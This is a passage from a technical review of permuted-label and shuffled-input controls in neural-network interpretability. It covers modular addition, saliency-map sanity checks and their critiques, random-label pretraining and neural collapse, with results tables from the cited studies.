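| Effective rank (how many directions the layer uses, rescaled) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

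The level-spacing ratio is the same in all three networks, so it contains no information about what they learned. The outlier fraction is far higher with shuffled labels than with true ones, so a high fraction would not be a sign that a network had learned the task. Training on shuffled labels produces about two-thirds of the tail exponent's fall from 6.5 to 2.1, but a researcher with only an untrained control would attribute the whole fall to the task. Both kinds of training lower the effective rank from 0.72, to 0.47 with shuffled labels and 0.61 with true labels. With only the shuffled control, the true labels would seem to raise it.

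Even the direction of a difference may not carry over to other networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the inner layers of its networks had much higher rank with random labels than with true ones, whereas the digit network's first layer had lower rank with random labels. The results don't contradict each other, because they concern different layers and perhaps different measures of rank, but they show that low rank is not a general sign of a learned rule.

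### The objection from held-out accuracy

A permuted-label control can match the real-task network's training accuracy but not its held-out accuracy. No rule connects the control's labels with its inputs, so its accuracy on new examples stays at chance however long it trains. On test images, the real-task digit network scored 98.3 per cent and its control scored 9.9 per cent. A researcher who finds circles only in the real-task network has compared a network that generalises with one that does not. Perhaps any network that generalises would show circles, whatever rule it had learned.

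Networks matched on one quantity may still differ in weight size or training length. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks had to move their weights far from the starting values to fit noisy labels. A score that responds to either difference could distinguish the networks without measuring anything about the rule.

The researcher altered only the labels, but the labels could have affected the score through generalisation, weight size or training length. How much this weakens a claim depends on the claim. The claim that a network has circles because it learned to add already includes generalisation, because a network that has learned the rule can also do held-out sums. It is still open whether addition matters or whether learning any rule would do. Weight size and training length are not part of the claim, so if either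 explains the difference, the claim is wrong even though the null hypothesis was correctly rejected.

The choice of inputs can make the problem worse. Some scores measure agreement between repeat runs, for instance to support a claim that networks share a subspace. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels agreed on the training examples but differed substantially on unseen inputs. Gu and Tresp (2019) had earlier summarised a similar comparison as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize" in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*. An agreement score computed on held-out inputs is therefore likely to favour the real-task networks. Computing it on training inputs too would show how much of the difference depends on the choice of inputs.

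In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, the separation between true and shuffled labels persisted throughout training when the comparison matched training loss instead of epochs, so training length is an unlikely explanation. Weight size could still explain the separation, because a network that moves its weights further may well push more eigenvalues out of the random range.

### Training on the complete table

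Training on every pair in modular addition removes held-out accuracy from the comparison. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for p = 23, training a two-layer network of 512 neurons on all 529 pairs. In every run, each neuron's weights ended up following a cosine wave of a single frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* also trains on complete tables, and proves a corresponding result for finite groups in general, under simplified training dynamics. The waves can therefore form without a held-out set or a delayed jump in accuracy. A control that had fitted a shuffled complete table would have the same accuracy as the real-task network, because there would be no held-out pairs on which the two could differ.

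The remedy leaves no held-out pairs, so the researcher can no longer check from the answers whether a network has learned the rule. The two networks can also still differ in weight size and training time. The score may have to change too. He and colleagues found neurons that together covered all 11 available frequencies, so a Gini coefficient computed over the whole network would miss structure that a neuron-by-neuron score would detect.

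An ordinary shuffle can also produce labels that the control network's design prevents it from fitting. He and colleagues' network adds the representations of its two inputs before doing anything else, so it must give the same answer to a + b and b + a. An ordinary shuffle gives those two cells different labels about 96 per cent of the time. The table has 23 cells on its diagonal and 253 mirrored pairs, and the network can get only one cell right in each mismatched pair, so its training accuracy could not exceed about 54 per cent, however wide it was. Shuffling the mirrored pairs as units and the diagonal cells among themselves keeps the answer counts and makes the labels consistent with the design. Giving each input its own embedding, as the group-composition networks do, also works, provided the real-task network has the same design.

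### Other rules and partly destroyed rules

A control trained on a different, learnable task can also match the real-task network on held-out accuracy. It might learn multiplication modulo p or another Latin square, a table in which every answer appears once in each row and column. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (2026) uses tables of this kind. If this control generalises equally well but scores low, generalisation alone does not produce the structure. A high score is harder to interpret, because the two rules may share the property that matters. For example, replacing each number with its discrete logarithm turns multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo a prime into addition. Circles in both networks would refute the claim that circles are specific to addition, but not the claim that they are specific to rules of this cyclic type.

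Researchers can also vary how much of the rule they destroy. Tang and colleagues permuted between 0 and 100 per cent of the training labels and trained every network for 60,000 steps. With up to 10 per cent permuted, the transformers grokked and a prominent loop appeared in their embeddings. With 20 per cent or more, training accuracy was still high, but the networks did not generalise within the 60,000 steps and the loop faded.

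The result at 20 per cent is the most informative, because about four-fifths of the labels still followed the addition rule. Having the rule in most of the data was not enough to produce the loop, which appeared only in networks that learned the rule well enough to generalise, as the structure claim would predict. However, the networks at 20 per cent also had to memorise more wrong labels, so weight size remains a possible explanation. Generalisation and loops declined together, so the experiment can't show whether learning some other rule would have produced loops too.

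Some of the published evidence for this decline is weaker than it looks. The correlation between test accuracy and the most prominent loop in the transformer's embeddings fell from 0.69 with 10 per cent of the labels permuted to 0.08 with 20 per cent. But if test accuracy stays low throughout training, it varies little and may correlate weakly with any measure. A plot of the loop measure itself over training is better evidence. The correlation fell more gradually in the MLPs. In their third hidden layer it was 0.76 with true labels, 0.56 with half the labels permuted and −0.05 with all of them permuted.

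### Positive controls

A low score on the control is informative only if the score would have been higher had the structure been there. A positive control tests this by computing the score on a network or layer with known structure.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested a score on artificial layers whose hidden units all share the same strongest frequency. The score measures how many units share that frequency, so it should be 1.00 for these layers. An earlier form gave only 0.52 on one task and 0.58 on another, because it counted two equivalent versions of each frequency separately and rounding errors decided which version each unit counted towards. The corrected score gives 1.00 on these layers. Without them, a researcher could have mistaken the low values for a fact about the networks.

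The artificial layers also show that the score can miss regular structure when the answers are in the wrong order. For multiplication modulo 97, a layer in which every unit used one frequency scored 1.00 with the answers in the order suited to the task, but a median of 0.35 with them in numerical order. Sivasankar required at least 0.50 to count a network as organised, so a perfectly regular layer would usually have failed with the answers in numerical order.

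Whether a score counts as low also depends on the baseline. In one of Sivasankar's tasks, the 95th percentile of scores was 0.08 for random noise but 0.40 for untrained networks. A network scoring 0.30 would have looked highly structured compared with the noise, but untrained networks sometimes score that high.

Artificial layers are cleaner than trained ones. For example, a network that has memorised thousands of labels may have large weights that hide a faint circle. To test for this, the researcher can add a circle to the embeddings of a trained permuted-label control and increase its strength until the score detects it. If the score fails to detect even a strong circle, the control's low score doesn't support the claim.

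### Settings tuned on the real task

Training both networks with the same learning rate and weight decay can make the comparison unfair, because researchers often tune those values until the real-task network behaves well.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) shows how the choice of settings can change a comparison with a control. In neuroscience, researchers compare models built on an animal's measured wiring with models whose wiring they have shuffled. The wiring diagram doesn't specify some of the model's settings, such as how excitable each type of cell is. One of Liu's models represents the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly brain, and is scored on how accurately it remembers whether each of 60 odours was good or bad. With settings under which the real wiring learned well, it scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version. The difference was the same when Liu tuned each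 wiring separately. When Liu restricted the separate tuning to settings consistent with evidence about the cells, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower than the shuffled version.

The result depended on the share of one cell type among the active cells. The real wiring did worse as this share rose, while the shuffled wiring was almost unaffected, so choosing settings under which the real wiring learned meant choosing a low share. Imaging studies imply a share of about 44 per cent. Near that value, the model with the real wiring reached the learning criterion in only 1 of 120 settings, so Liu attributes the poor learning to the model rather than to the fly's wiring. The claimed advantage of keeping reward and punishment signals separate was less fragile, since it had the same sign under all three ways of tuning.

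Liu also derives how large an advantage tuning can create when there is no true difference. Suppose that the two scores are normally distributed across settings, with the same mean and standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, and that the researcher keeps only the share p of settings in which the real network scores highest. The real network's expected advantage is then

σ(1 − r) × φ(z)/p

where φ is the standard normal curve and z is the cut-off that a share p exceeds. With σ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, keeping half of the settings creates an advantage of about 0.04, and keeping a tenth creates one of about 0.09.

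Interpretability researchers may select recipes by held-out accuracy instead of by the structure score. Under Liu's more general formula, the advantage then favours the real-task network if the selection criterion is positively correlated with the difference between the two scores. Such a correlation is plausible in modular addition, because circles and held-out accuracy tend to appear together. Choosing recipes under which the network groks would then also select for prominent circles.

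Liu measured the effect of tuning directly with placebo comparisons, which treated one shuffled wiring as if it were the real one. For one type of shuffle in a model of the fly's sense of direction, tuning alone created an advantage of 0.18, compared with an apparent real effect of 0.42. A researcher can run the same check with permuted labels by tuning the training recipe on one shuffled labelling, then using that recipe to train networks on other shuffled labellings. Any systematic difference in score between the first labelling and the others comes from the tuning.

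The usual remedy is to tune each network separately, putting the same effort into getting each to full accuracy. The mushroom-body result shows that this isn't always enough, so it is safer to report the comparison over a range of training recipes, including those under which the real-task network does poorly.

A control should also start from fresh random weights. In a model of the fly's visual system, Liu reflected every connection, which produced a mirrored network with a known solution almost as good as the original. With the original network's settings, the mirrored network had a median error of 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the original, 5.74 for a network with shuffled connections, and 5.77 for always predicting no motion. Even after 20,000 iterations of retraining from the original's weights, the mirrored network did worse than the shuffled one. A control that starts from the real-task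 network's weights can therefore do badly even when a good solution exists for it.

### A robot policy trained on shuffled geometry

In *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM*, Li, Sun and He (2026) used a control that changed how they interpreted their result. They adapted a small language model to operate a simulated robot arm and tested whether it learned better with explicit geometry, given as six numbers per time step that mainly described how far the object and the goal had moved and turned. One version received none of these numbers, another received them in the correct order, and a control version received them shuffled within each training episode but in the correct order at test time.

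Li and colleagues trained each version with three seeds on three tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated object-handling tasks. They tested every seed on ten new starting positions per task, or 30 attempts per seed.

| Successful attempts | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No geometry | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
| Correct geometry | 11 | 10 | 5 | 26 |
| Geometry shuffled in training | 13 | 8 | 12 | 33 |

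Without the shuffled control, geometry seems to help slightly, with 26 successes against 22, a difference well within chance (p = 0.54). If the benefit came from matching the geometry to the robot's actions, shuffling should have removed it, but the shuffled version had the most successes. Li and colleagues conclude that correct alignment during training gave no reliable advantage with this recipe. They suggest the shuffled numbers might have acted as a regulariser, like noise added to prevent overfitting, or the recipe might have limited both versions.

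The results don't establish that shuffling is better. The shuffled version did better than correct geometry on two seeds and worse on the third, and the overall difference has a p-value of 0.28. Six of its seven extra successes came from one task, which neither of the other versions completed. Without that task, the shuffled version succeeded 27 times out of 60 and correct geometry 26. The p-values are also less reliable because their calculation assumes that attempts by the same trained network are independent.

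This control largely avoids the objection from held-out accuracy. Li and colleagues shuffled one input, the geometry, and left the actions to be learned unchanged, so the control could still learn the tasks from the camera images, the instructions and the robot's own state. It also fitted its training data as well as the version with correct geometry, with average errors of 0.214 and 0.217. But they shuffled the geometry only within each episode, so facts about the whole episode, such as how much the object moved in total, remained available. The control therefore tested only whether the timing of the geometry mattered.

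Both geometry versions received correct numbers at test time, so the scores don't show whether either relied on the numbers when acting. Li and colleagues note that switching off the geometry input at test time would answer that question.

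## Saliency maps tested on classifiers trained with permuted labels

One early permuted-label control tested saliency maps, an interpretability tool, rather than a finding about a network. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how strongly it influenced a classifier's answer. Laid over the image, the scores should show which parts the network relied on.

By 2018 researchers had many ways to compute these scores, and often preferred the ones that gave the most convincing pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to replace that judgement. Both measure how similar a trained network's map is to a map of the same image from a second network that has not learned the task. High similarity counts against the method, because it means the map can't be showing what the first network learned.

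### The weight test and the label test

The model parameter randomisation test, or weight test, resets the trained network's weights to random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down. The data randomisation test, or label test, uses a network trained on permuted labels as a control.

Adebayo and colleagues permuted the training labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They trained an MLP and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers on each dataset. With true labels, these architectures classified about 99 per cent of the test digits correctly. With permuted labels, every network passed 95 per cent training accuracy, while test accuracy stayed at chance. At 95 per cent, a network could still get up to 3,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training labels wrong.

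Adebayo and colleagues then computed maps of the same test images from both networks and compared them by eye and by Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by score. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Pixels that support the network's answer have positive scores and pixels that count against it have negative ones, and they computed the correlation both with these signs and with absolute values. Two other measures, one comparing local patterns (the structural similarity index, SSIM) and one comparing edge directions, appear only in the weight test on ImageNet photographs.

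| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result with permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with the pixel | Map changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the image | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer, giving a coarse map | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Map changes, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |
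| Guided GradCAM | Product of the two methods above | Fails in the overall verdict on both tests |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the digit's shape remains |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient between a black image and the input, multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the digit's shape remains |

Adebayo and colleagues find that the gradient and GradCAM pass their two tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail. For methods that multiply by the input, visual inspection of the maps and rank correlations lead to different conclusions.

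The label test provides weaker evidence against Guided Backpropagation than the weight test does. In the weight test, the method produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a skeletal X-ray for a trained network and one with random weights. The maps did change when the network was trained on permuted labels, but the objection is that an analyst would still find them plausible.

The label test also lacks a baseline. For a low correlation to be evidence that the labels matter, maps from two networks trained on the true labels with different seeds must agree more closely. This baseline is especially important on test images, because networks that have memorised the same random labels can differ substantially there, as described earlier.

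### How a map can redraw the image

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It involves no network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. They explain how this can happen with a network of one convolutional layer. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter w over the image x, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for pixel (i, j) is then

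∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where S is the network's output, k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of the image, all nine values of a are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same score. Near an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the score changes. Training on other labels would change the filter, but the edges of the image would stay where they are.

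Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks. The example can't explain why the plain gradient passes and Guided Backpropagation fails, because both act as edge detectors in it. For Guided Backpropagation, they cite earlier theoretical work in which the method seemed to recover part of the input.

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients preserve the digit's outline even if the gradients are random, because both methods multiply by the pixel's value. A black pixel therefore gets a score of zero whatever the network has learned.

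Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed this with permuted MNIST labels. Integrated Gradients kept the structure of the digit with the multiplication and almost none of it without. They also ran the label test on the language model BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. The word scores from the true-label and random-label networks looked quite different, so the failure on digits doesn't carry over to text.

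### Three correlations for the same comparison

Whether a saliency method passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In the weight test on ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues plotted the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients as they randomised more of the network. The correlation stayed high when they used absolute values, but when they kept the signs it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

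Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the discrepancy on MNIST in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They compared Integrated Gradients maps before and after randomising the weights, averaging over 50 digits.

| Scores used | Pixels used | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | All | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values | Only those that are not black | About 0.4 |
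| Signed values | All | 0 |

The value near 1 comes from the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical digit image. With absolute values, they all tie for the lowest rank in both maps. If a share p of the pixels is not black, and the two maps are unrelated on those pixels, the correlation in a large image is

3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²)

which is 0.98 at p = 0.2. With signs, the black pixels move to the middle of both rankings, between the negative and positive scores, and no longer raise the correlation.

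Even the correlation of 0.4 does not show that the maps share anything learned. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digit by two unrelated random vectors, the absolute values of the products had an average correlation of 0.424 on the non-black pixels. That is the value to expect under the null hypothesis for this method and these images. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing maps of ImageNet photographs with random noise, which gave correlations close to zero. Noise has no black pixels in common with a digit, so this calibration could not reveal the problem. The arithmetic depends only on the image and the method, so it also applies to the label test.

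Adebayo and colleagues answer the objection in their later paper by reporting both correlations and treating the difference between them as a finding. Which correlation matters depends on how people use the maps. If software shows only absolute values, the two maps look nearly identical to the user, even though their signed scores are unrelated. Sundararajan and Taly accept that careless visualisation can lose this information, but they attribute the loss to the display rather than the method.

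### Images in which only one object matters

The choice of test images can also determine whether a saliency method passes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only thing in an MNIST image. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, but an untrained network may respond to it too. A method that described both networks correctly would then produce similar maps and fail the test. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

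They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map.

- In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to recognise which images were incomplete.
- In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99 per cent test accuracy.
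- In a third, they paired photographs from two groups of ImageNet classes, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. The network reached about 77 per cent test accuracy.

On all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation's maps for trained and untrained networks were visibly different. In the tasks with two objects, it highlighted the relevant one, as did the plain gradient. This is good evidence against the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network altogether, although it consists of example maps judged by eye. Someone working with ordinary photographs of single objects still can't rely on the method to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests, but conclude that the tests may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

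Their experiments concern untrained networks, but the objection also applies to permuted labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says a good method should return irrelevant maps for a network trained on random labels. But a network that has memorised more than 95 per cent of its shuffled digit labels must tell individual digit images apart, and nearly all the information for doing so is in the strokes. A correct map of this network would therefore highlight strokes too, perhaps with different signs. The two networks trained on digits with added shapes make a better comparison, because both generalise and the correct map is known for each.

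The verdict on Guided Backpropagation changed again, this time to a pass, in a label test on object detectors, which locate and name objects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on images of marine debris with random class labels and noisy object positions. The other three methods they tried also passed. However, they judged the maps by eye, and for some objects the control's maps differed from those of the normally trained detector only in intensity and texture. They also stopped training at 80 per cent mean average precision (a measure of detection accuracy) on the training set, so the control may have produced different maps partly because it had not fully fitted its labels.

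### Noise and leftover features in the weight test

Later criticism focuses on the weight test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 ImageNet images to compare how the weight test and an occlusion test rank saliency methods. For the occlusion test, they blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on occlusion, but did worse than all three on weight randomisation.

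They give two reasons for the gap. First, SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, so a method that returned pure noise would get a nearly perfect score on the randomisation test, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. Second, randomising from the output layer down leaves the lower layers intact, and strong signals from those layers tend to remain dominant after passing through the random weights. By their theorem, if one group of signals is ten times as strong as another group of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to a positive sum. The randomised network therefore still responds to many of the same parts of the image, and a faithful map should reflect that.

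The first reason also applies to the label test, because rank correlation favours noisy maps there too. The second does not apply directly, because a permuted-label control learns all its layers from scratch. Binder and colleagues would keep weight randomisation as a yes-or-no test but stop using it to rank methods. Their abstract, as published in 2023, is milder than the preprint's and warns that the test "can be overinterpreted".

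Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. The other drops the comparison of maps and measures how much more complex the map becomes when all weights are random:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map from the randomised network, and ξ is the entropy of a map's scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over their range. The researchers tested ten methods on four combinations of network and data set.

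With the entropy version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so every method passes if the test is scored yes or no. Under the repaired tests, a map of random scores still ranked above GradCAM or SmoothGrad in some settings. Hedström and colleagues scored the tests' reliability from 0 to 1, and the entropy version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings but never above 0.74.

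### Which test researchers run

Some papers have applied the label test to larger networks. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) reports that the maps from both methods it studied looked completely different after VGG19, a large image classifier, was retrained on ImageNet photographs with random labels. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) follows the original procedure, including the 95 per cent threshold.

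Examples from 2025 and 2026 more often use the weight test, but they are too few to show how common each test is. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises layers in three orders, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the entropy version to satellite and aerial images. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a classifier and acknowledges the published criticism of this procedure. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, relies on a fall in average saliency after randomising the weights, which doesn't show that the pattern of the map changed.

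One likely reason for the preference is that only the label test requires training a second network. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the weight test on detectors for COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, but used the marine debris images for the label test to save training time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, still includes both tests and describes them as necessary but not sufficient.

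Some researchers train a network on permuted labels without comparing saliency maps. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) describes a network that predicts people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans. The loss fell on both training and test data when the network was trained with true scores, but only on training data when the scores were shuffled. The paper concludes that the network's predictions reflect genuine neuroanatomical signal rather than spurious correlations. But shuffling removes every relation between scans and scores, including any that runs through age or head size, so the control can't distinguish spurious correlations from genuine ones.

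## Structure that appears when networks memorise random labels

To memorise shuffled labels, a network has to tell its training examples apart, which changes its weights and activations in systematic ways. A permuted-label control can show structure that comes from the inputs, since shuffling the labels doesn't change them. It can also show structure that comes from fitting labels of any kind, because the network has to group the examples that share a label.

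### First-layer weights line up with the inputs

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) gave the first detailed account of the inputs' contribution in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* They compared the principal components of a network's first-layer weights with those of its data.

A 3 × 3 patch of a colour photograph consists of 27 numbers, which vary together because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Principal components are perpendicular directions along which the variation is uncorrelated, ordered by how much the patches vary along each. A first-layer filter of the same size is also a list of 27 numbers, so a collection of trained filters has principal components too. The weights are aligned with the data if the two sets of directions coincide.

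Maennel and colleagues prove that networks trained on random labels have aligned first-layer weights, on average over training runs. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, that the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and that the labels are independent of the inputs. The proof uses symmetry and is simplest when the data vary by a different amount along each component.

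1. Choose one principal component of the data and reverse the sign of every input along it. The distribution of the inputs stays the same, because a Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric along each component.
2. Reverse the initial first-layer weights along the same direction. Their distribution also stays the same, because it favours no direction.
3. Leave the labels alone. Since they are independent of the inputs, the reversed inputs are as likely to occur with these labels as the original inputs were. With true labels this step can fail, because reversing an input may change its class.
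4. The first layer uses the weights w and the input x only through the product w · x, which doesn't change when both are reversed. The loss is therefore the same, and the gradient for w is the original gradient reversed along the chosen direction.
5. Each training step then turns reversed weights into the reversed version of what it would otherwise have produced. After any number of steps, a set of weights and its reversed version are equally likely.
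6. Let wᵢ and wⱼ be a filter's weights along two different components. Reversing component i changes the sign of their product but not its average, so

E[wᵢwⱼ] = −E[wᵢwⱼ] = 0

The weights are therefore uncorrelated along the data's principal components, which makes those directions principal components of the weights as well.

The argument holds with momentum and ordinary weight decay, but not with a penalty on the weights' absolute values, because that penalty depends on the original pixel axes. Maennel and colleagues say it also covers Adam and AdaGrad, but in their usual form these optimisers rescale each weight separately, so step 5 can fail when a component mixes several pixels.

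An untrained network also passes this test of alignment. Its weights vary equally in every direction, so any set of perpendicular directions counts as their principal components. Training makes the variances unequal. In the experiments, as the data's spread along a component increases, the weights' spread along it typically rises and then falls. The curves for true and random labels on CIFAR10 have similar shapes.

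The alignment also appeared with photographs, which are not Gaussian. Maennel and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 256 first-layer filters on 50,000 CIFAR10 images. Throughout training, the filters were much better aligned with the image patches than with a random set of perpendicular directions, whether the labels were true or random. A likely reason is that such a small patch contains almost no information about an image's class. Alignment in a network trained on a real task is therefore poor evidence that the task shaped its filters.

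Measuring the directions well also takes many filters. When Maennel and colleagues compared two groups of 30 networks trained on random labels, the first principal components of the two groups' filters had a cosine similarity of 0.974, but the eleventh had a similarity of 0.598.

### When pre-training on random labels helps or hurts

Maennel and colleagues tested whether this structure is useful by training networks on random labels, replacing the final layer and training them again on different images from the same data set. They compared the second round of training with training from scratch under the same settings. Fitting random labels tends to enlarge the weights, which changes the effective learning rate, so they scaled each layer back to its initial norm before the second round, except in the ResNet18 networks.

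With VGG16, a large image classifier, pre-training on CIFAR10 sped up later training under some settings and slowed it down under others.

| Pre-training setting | Later training was faster | Later training was slower |
|---|---|---|
| Number of random classes | 5 | 50 |
| Images | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Epochs | 120 | 80 |
| Scale of initial weights | 0.526 | 0.612 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.009 |

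Both results come from 12 runs, and both held whether the 25,000 new images had true labels or fresh random ones. Four settings differ between the columns, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of classes caused the different results. In both cases, pre-training lowered the final test accuracy on true labels, even when it sped up training.

Maennel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to later layers. During pre-training, neurons in these layers come to respond to fewer images, and many stop responding altogether when the labels change. With the usual activation function, a neuron that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient and can't easily recover. Widening a layer reduced the harm in a smaller network.

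The speed-up comes at least partly from the inputs. Maennel and colleagues drew new random filters for a network with one convolutional layer, giving them the same covariance as the pre-trained ones, and this reproduced the benefit to within measurement error. They built the filters for a network with three convolutional layers directly from the data, using 16 principal components of the signals that reach each layer. They then trained this network on 20,000 images with true labels.

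| Starting filters in all three layers | Training / test accuracy after 100 steps | Training / test accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 31% / 31% | 58% / 53% |
| Pre-trained on random labels | 41% / 39% | 78% / 57% |
| 16 largest components of the data | 44% / 43% | 68% / 59% |
| 16 smallest components of the data | 15% / 15% | 47% / 44% |

The filters built from the largest components were made without labels, yet they matched or beat the pre-trained ones on test accuracy. The pre-trained network was still ten points ahead in training accuracy after 1,000 steps, so the components probably don't capture everything it had learned.

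Over four sets of experiments with 3,120 models in total, Maennel and colleagues found that pre-training on random labels very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. But in one ImageNet set of 600 models, only ResNet18 benefited. Its larger weights may explain the gain, since it was the architecture whose weights they had not scaled back. And when they pre-trained VGG16 on 50,000 ImageNet images with 1,000 random classes, it learned more slowly on 200,000 new images. The positive cases still show that random labels can produce useful features without the data augmentation used in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*.

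### Class clusters without meaningful classes

The last hidden layer often shows a different kind of structure, known as neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes how examples of the same class converge on their class mean late in training. The class means become equally far from their overall average and spread out at equal angles around it. The final layer's weight vectors line up with these means, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

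A model without any inputs also produces this regular geometry, so the geometry need not reflect what a network has learned about its classes. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) treats the last-layer activations as variables that training can set freely. In a simulation with three classes of three examples each, gradient descent from small random values brought the activations close to full collapse. Shuffling the labels in this model would only change which activations belong to which class, so the best solutions would keep their geometry.

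A network flexible enough to fit any labels may behave much like this model in its last layer, even though the model has no inputs. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) notes that the model suggests neural collapse depends only on the labels, and cites an earlier random-label experiment in support. It also reports an experiment with partly arbitrary labels, made by splitting each CIFAR10 class at random into two. After the network had reached full training accuracy on the 20 new classes, its activations formed 20 clusters, even though the images in the two halves of each class do not differ systematically. The inputs had more influence earlier in training.

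The exact geometry can also depend on settings unrelated to the task. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, analyse a free-activation model with balanced classes and one-hot labels, which give each class its own axis. The class means, measured from zero, change from the equal-angle arrangement to perpendicular directions as the penalty on the final layer's bias increases.

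Neural collapse also limits how many dimensions the last hidden layer uses. The deviations of the C class means from their average add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. A fully collapsed ten-class network therefore uses at most nine dimensions in that layer, apart from a constant offset, whether the labels are real or random, so a low dimension there is not evidence that the network learned a rule.

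### Separation at each stage of a network

The free-activation model describes only the last hidden layer. In *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, Majhi (2026) measured how far memorised classes separate at each stage of an image classifier.

At a given stage, each image is a point, and each class is a cloud of points. Majhi places a ball around every point of two classes, enlarges them all together and examines the region covered by both classes. The Euler characteristic summarises the shape of this region. In two dimensions, it is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. Majhi adds up its absolute value over a range of ball sizes, then divides the total by the average total for the same points with shuffled class labels.

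The result, called the interaction quotient, is around 1 if the two classes overlap as much as they would in a random split, and near 0 if they are well separated. The main measurements use 200 images per class, reduced to five dimensions, and 199 shuffles, which also give a p-value for each pair of classes. These shuffles happen after training, so they can't show what caused any separation.

Majhi therefore also trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 with one fixed random relabelling, as a task-destroyed control. After 150 epochs, it had 99.99 per cent training accuracy and 9.95 per cent accuracy on the true test labels. The quotients below are for the ten random classes it had memorised.

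| Stage of the network | Mean interaction quotient | Separated pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1.02 | 0 |
| Stage 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stage 2 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Stage 3, the last | 0.26 | 45 |

The random classes stayed as mixed as chance would predict until the last stage, which separated every pair of classes. Five ResNet-20 networks trained on true labels had a mean quotient of 0.16 at the last stage. Most of the quotient's fall from 1 therefore occurs without a rule linking images to classes.

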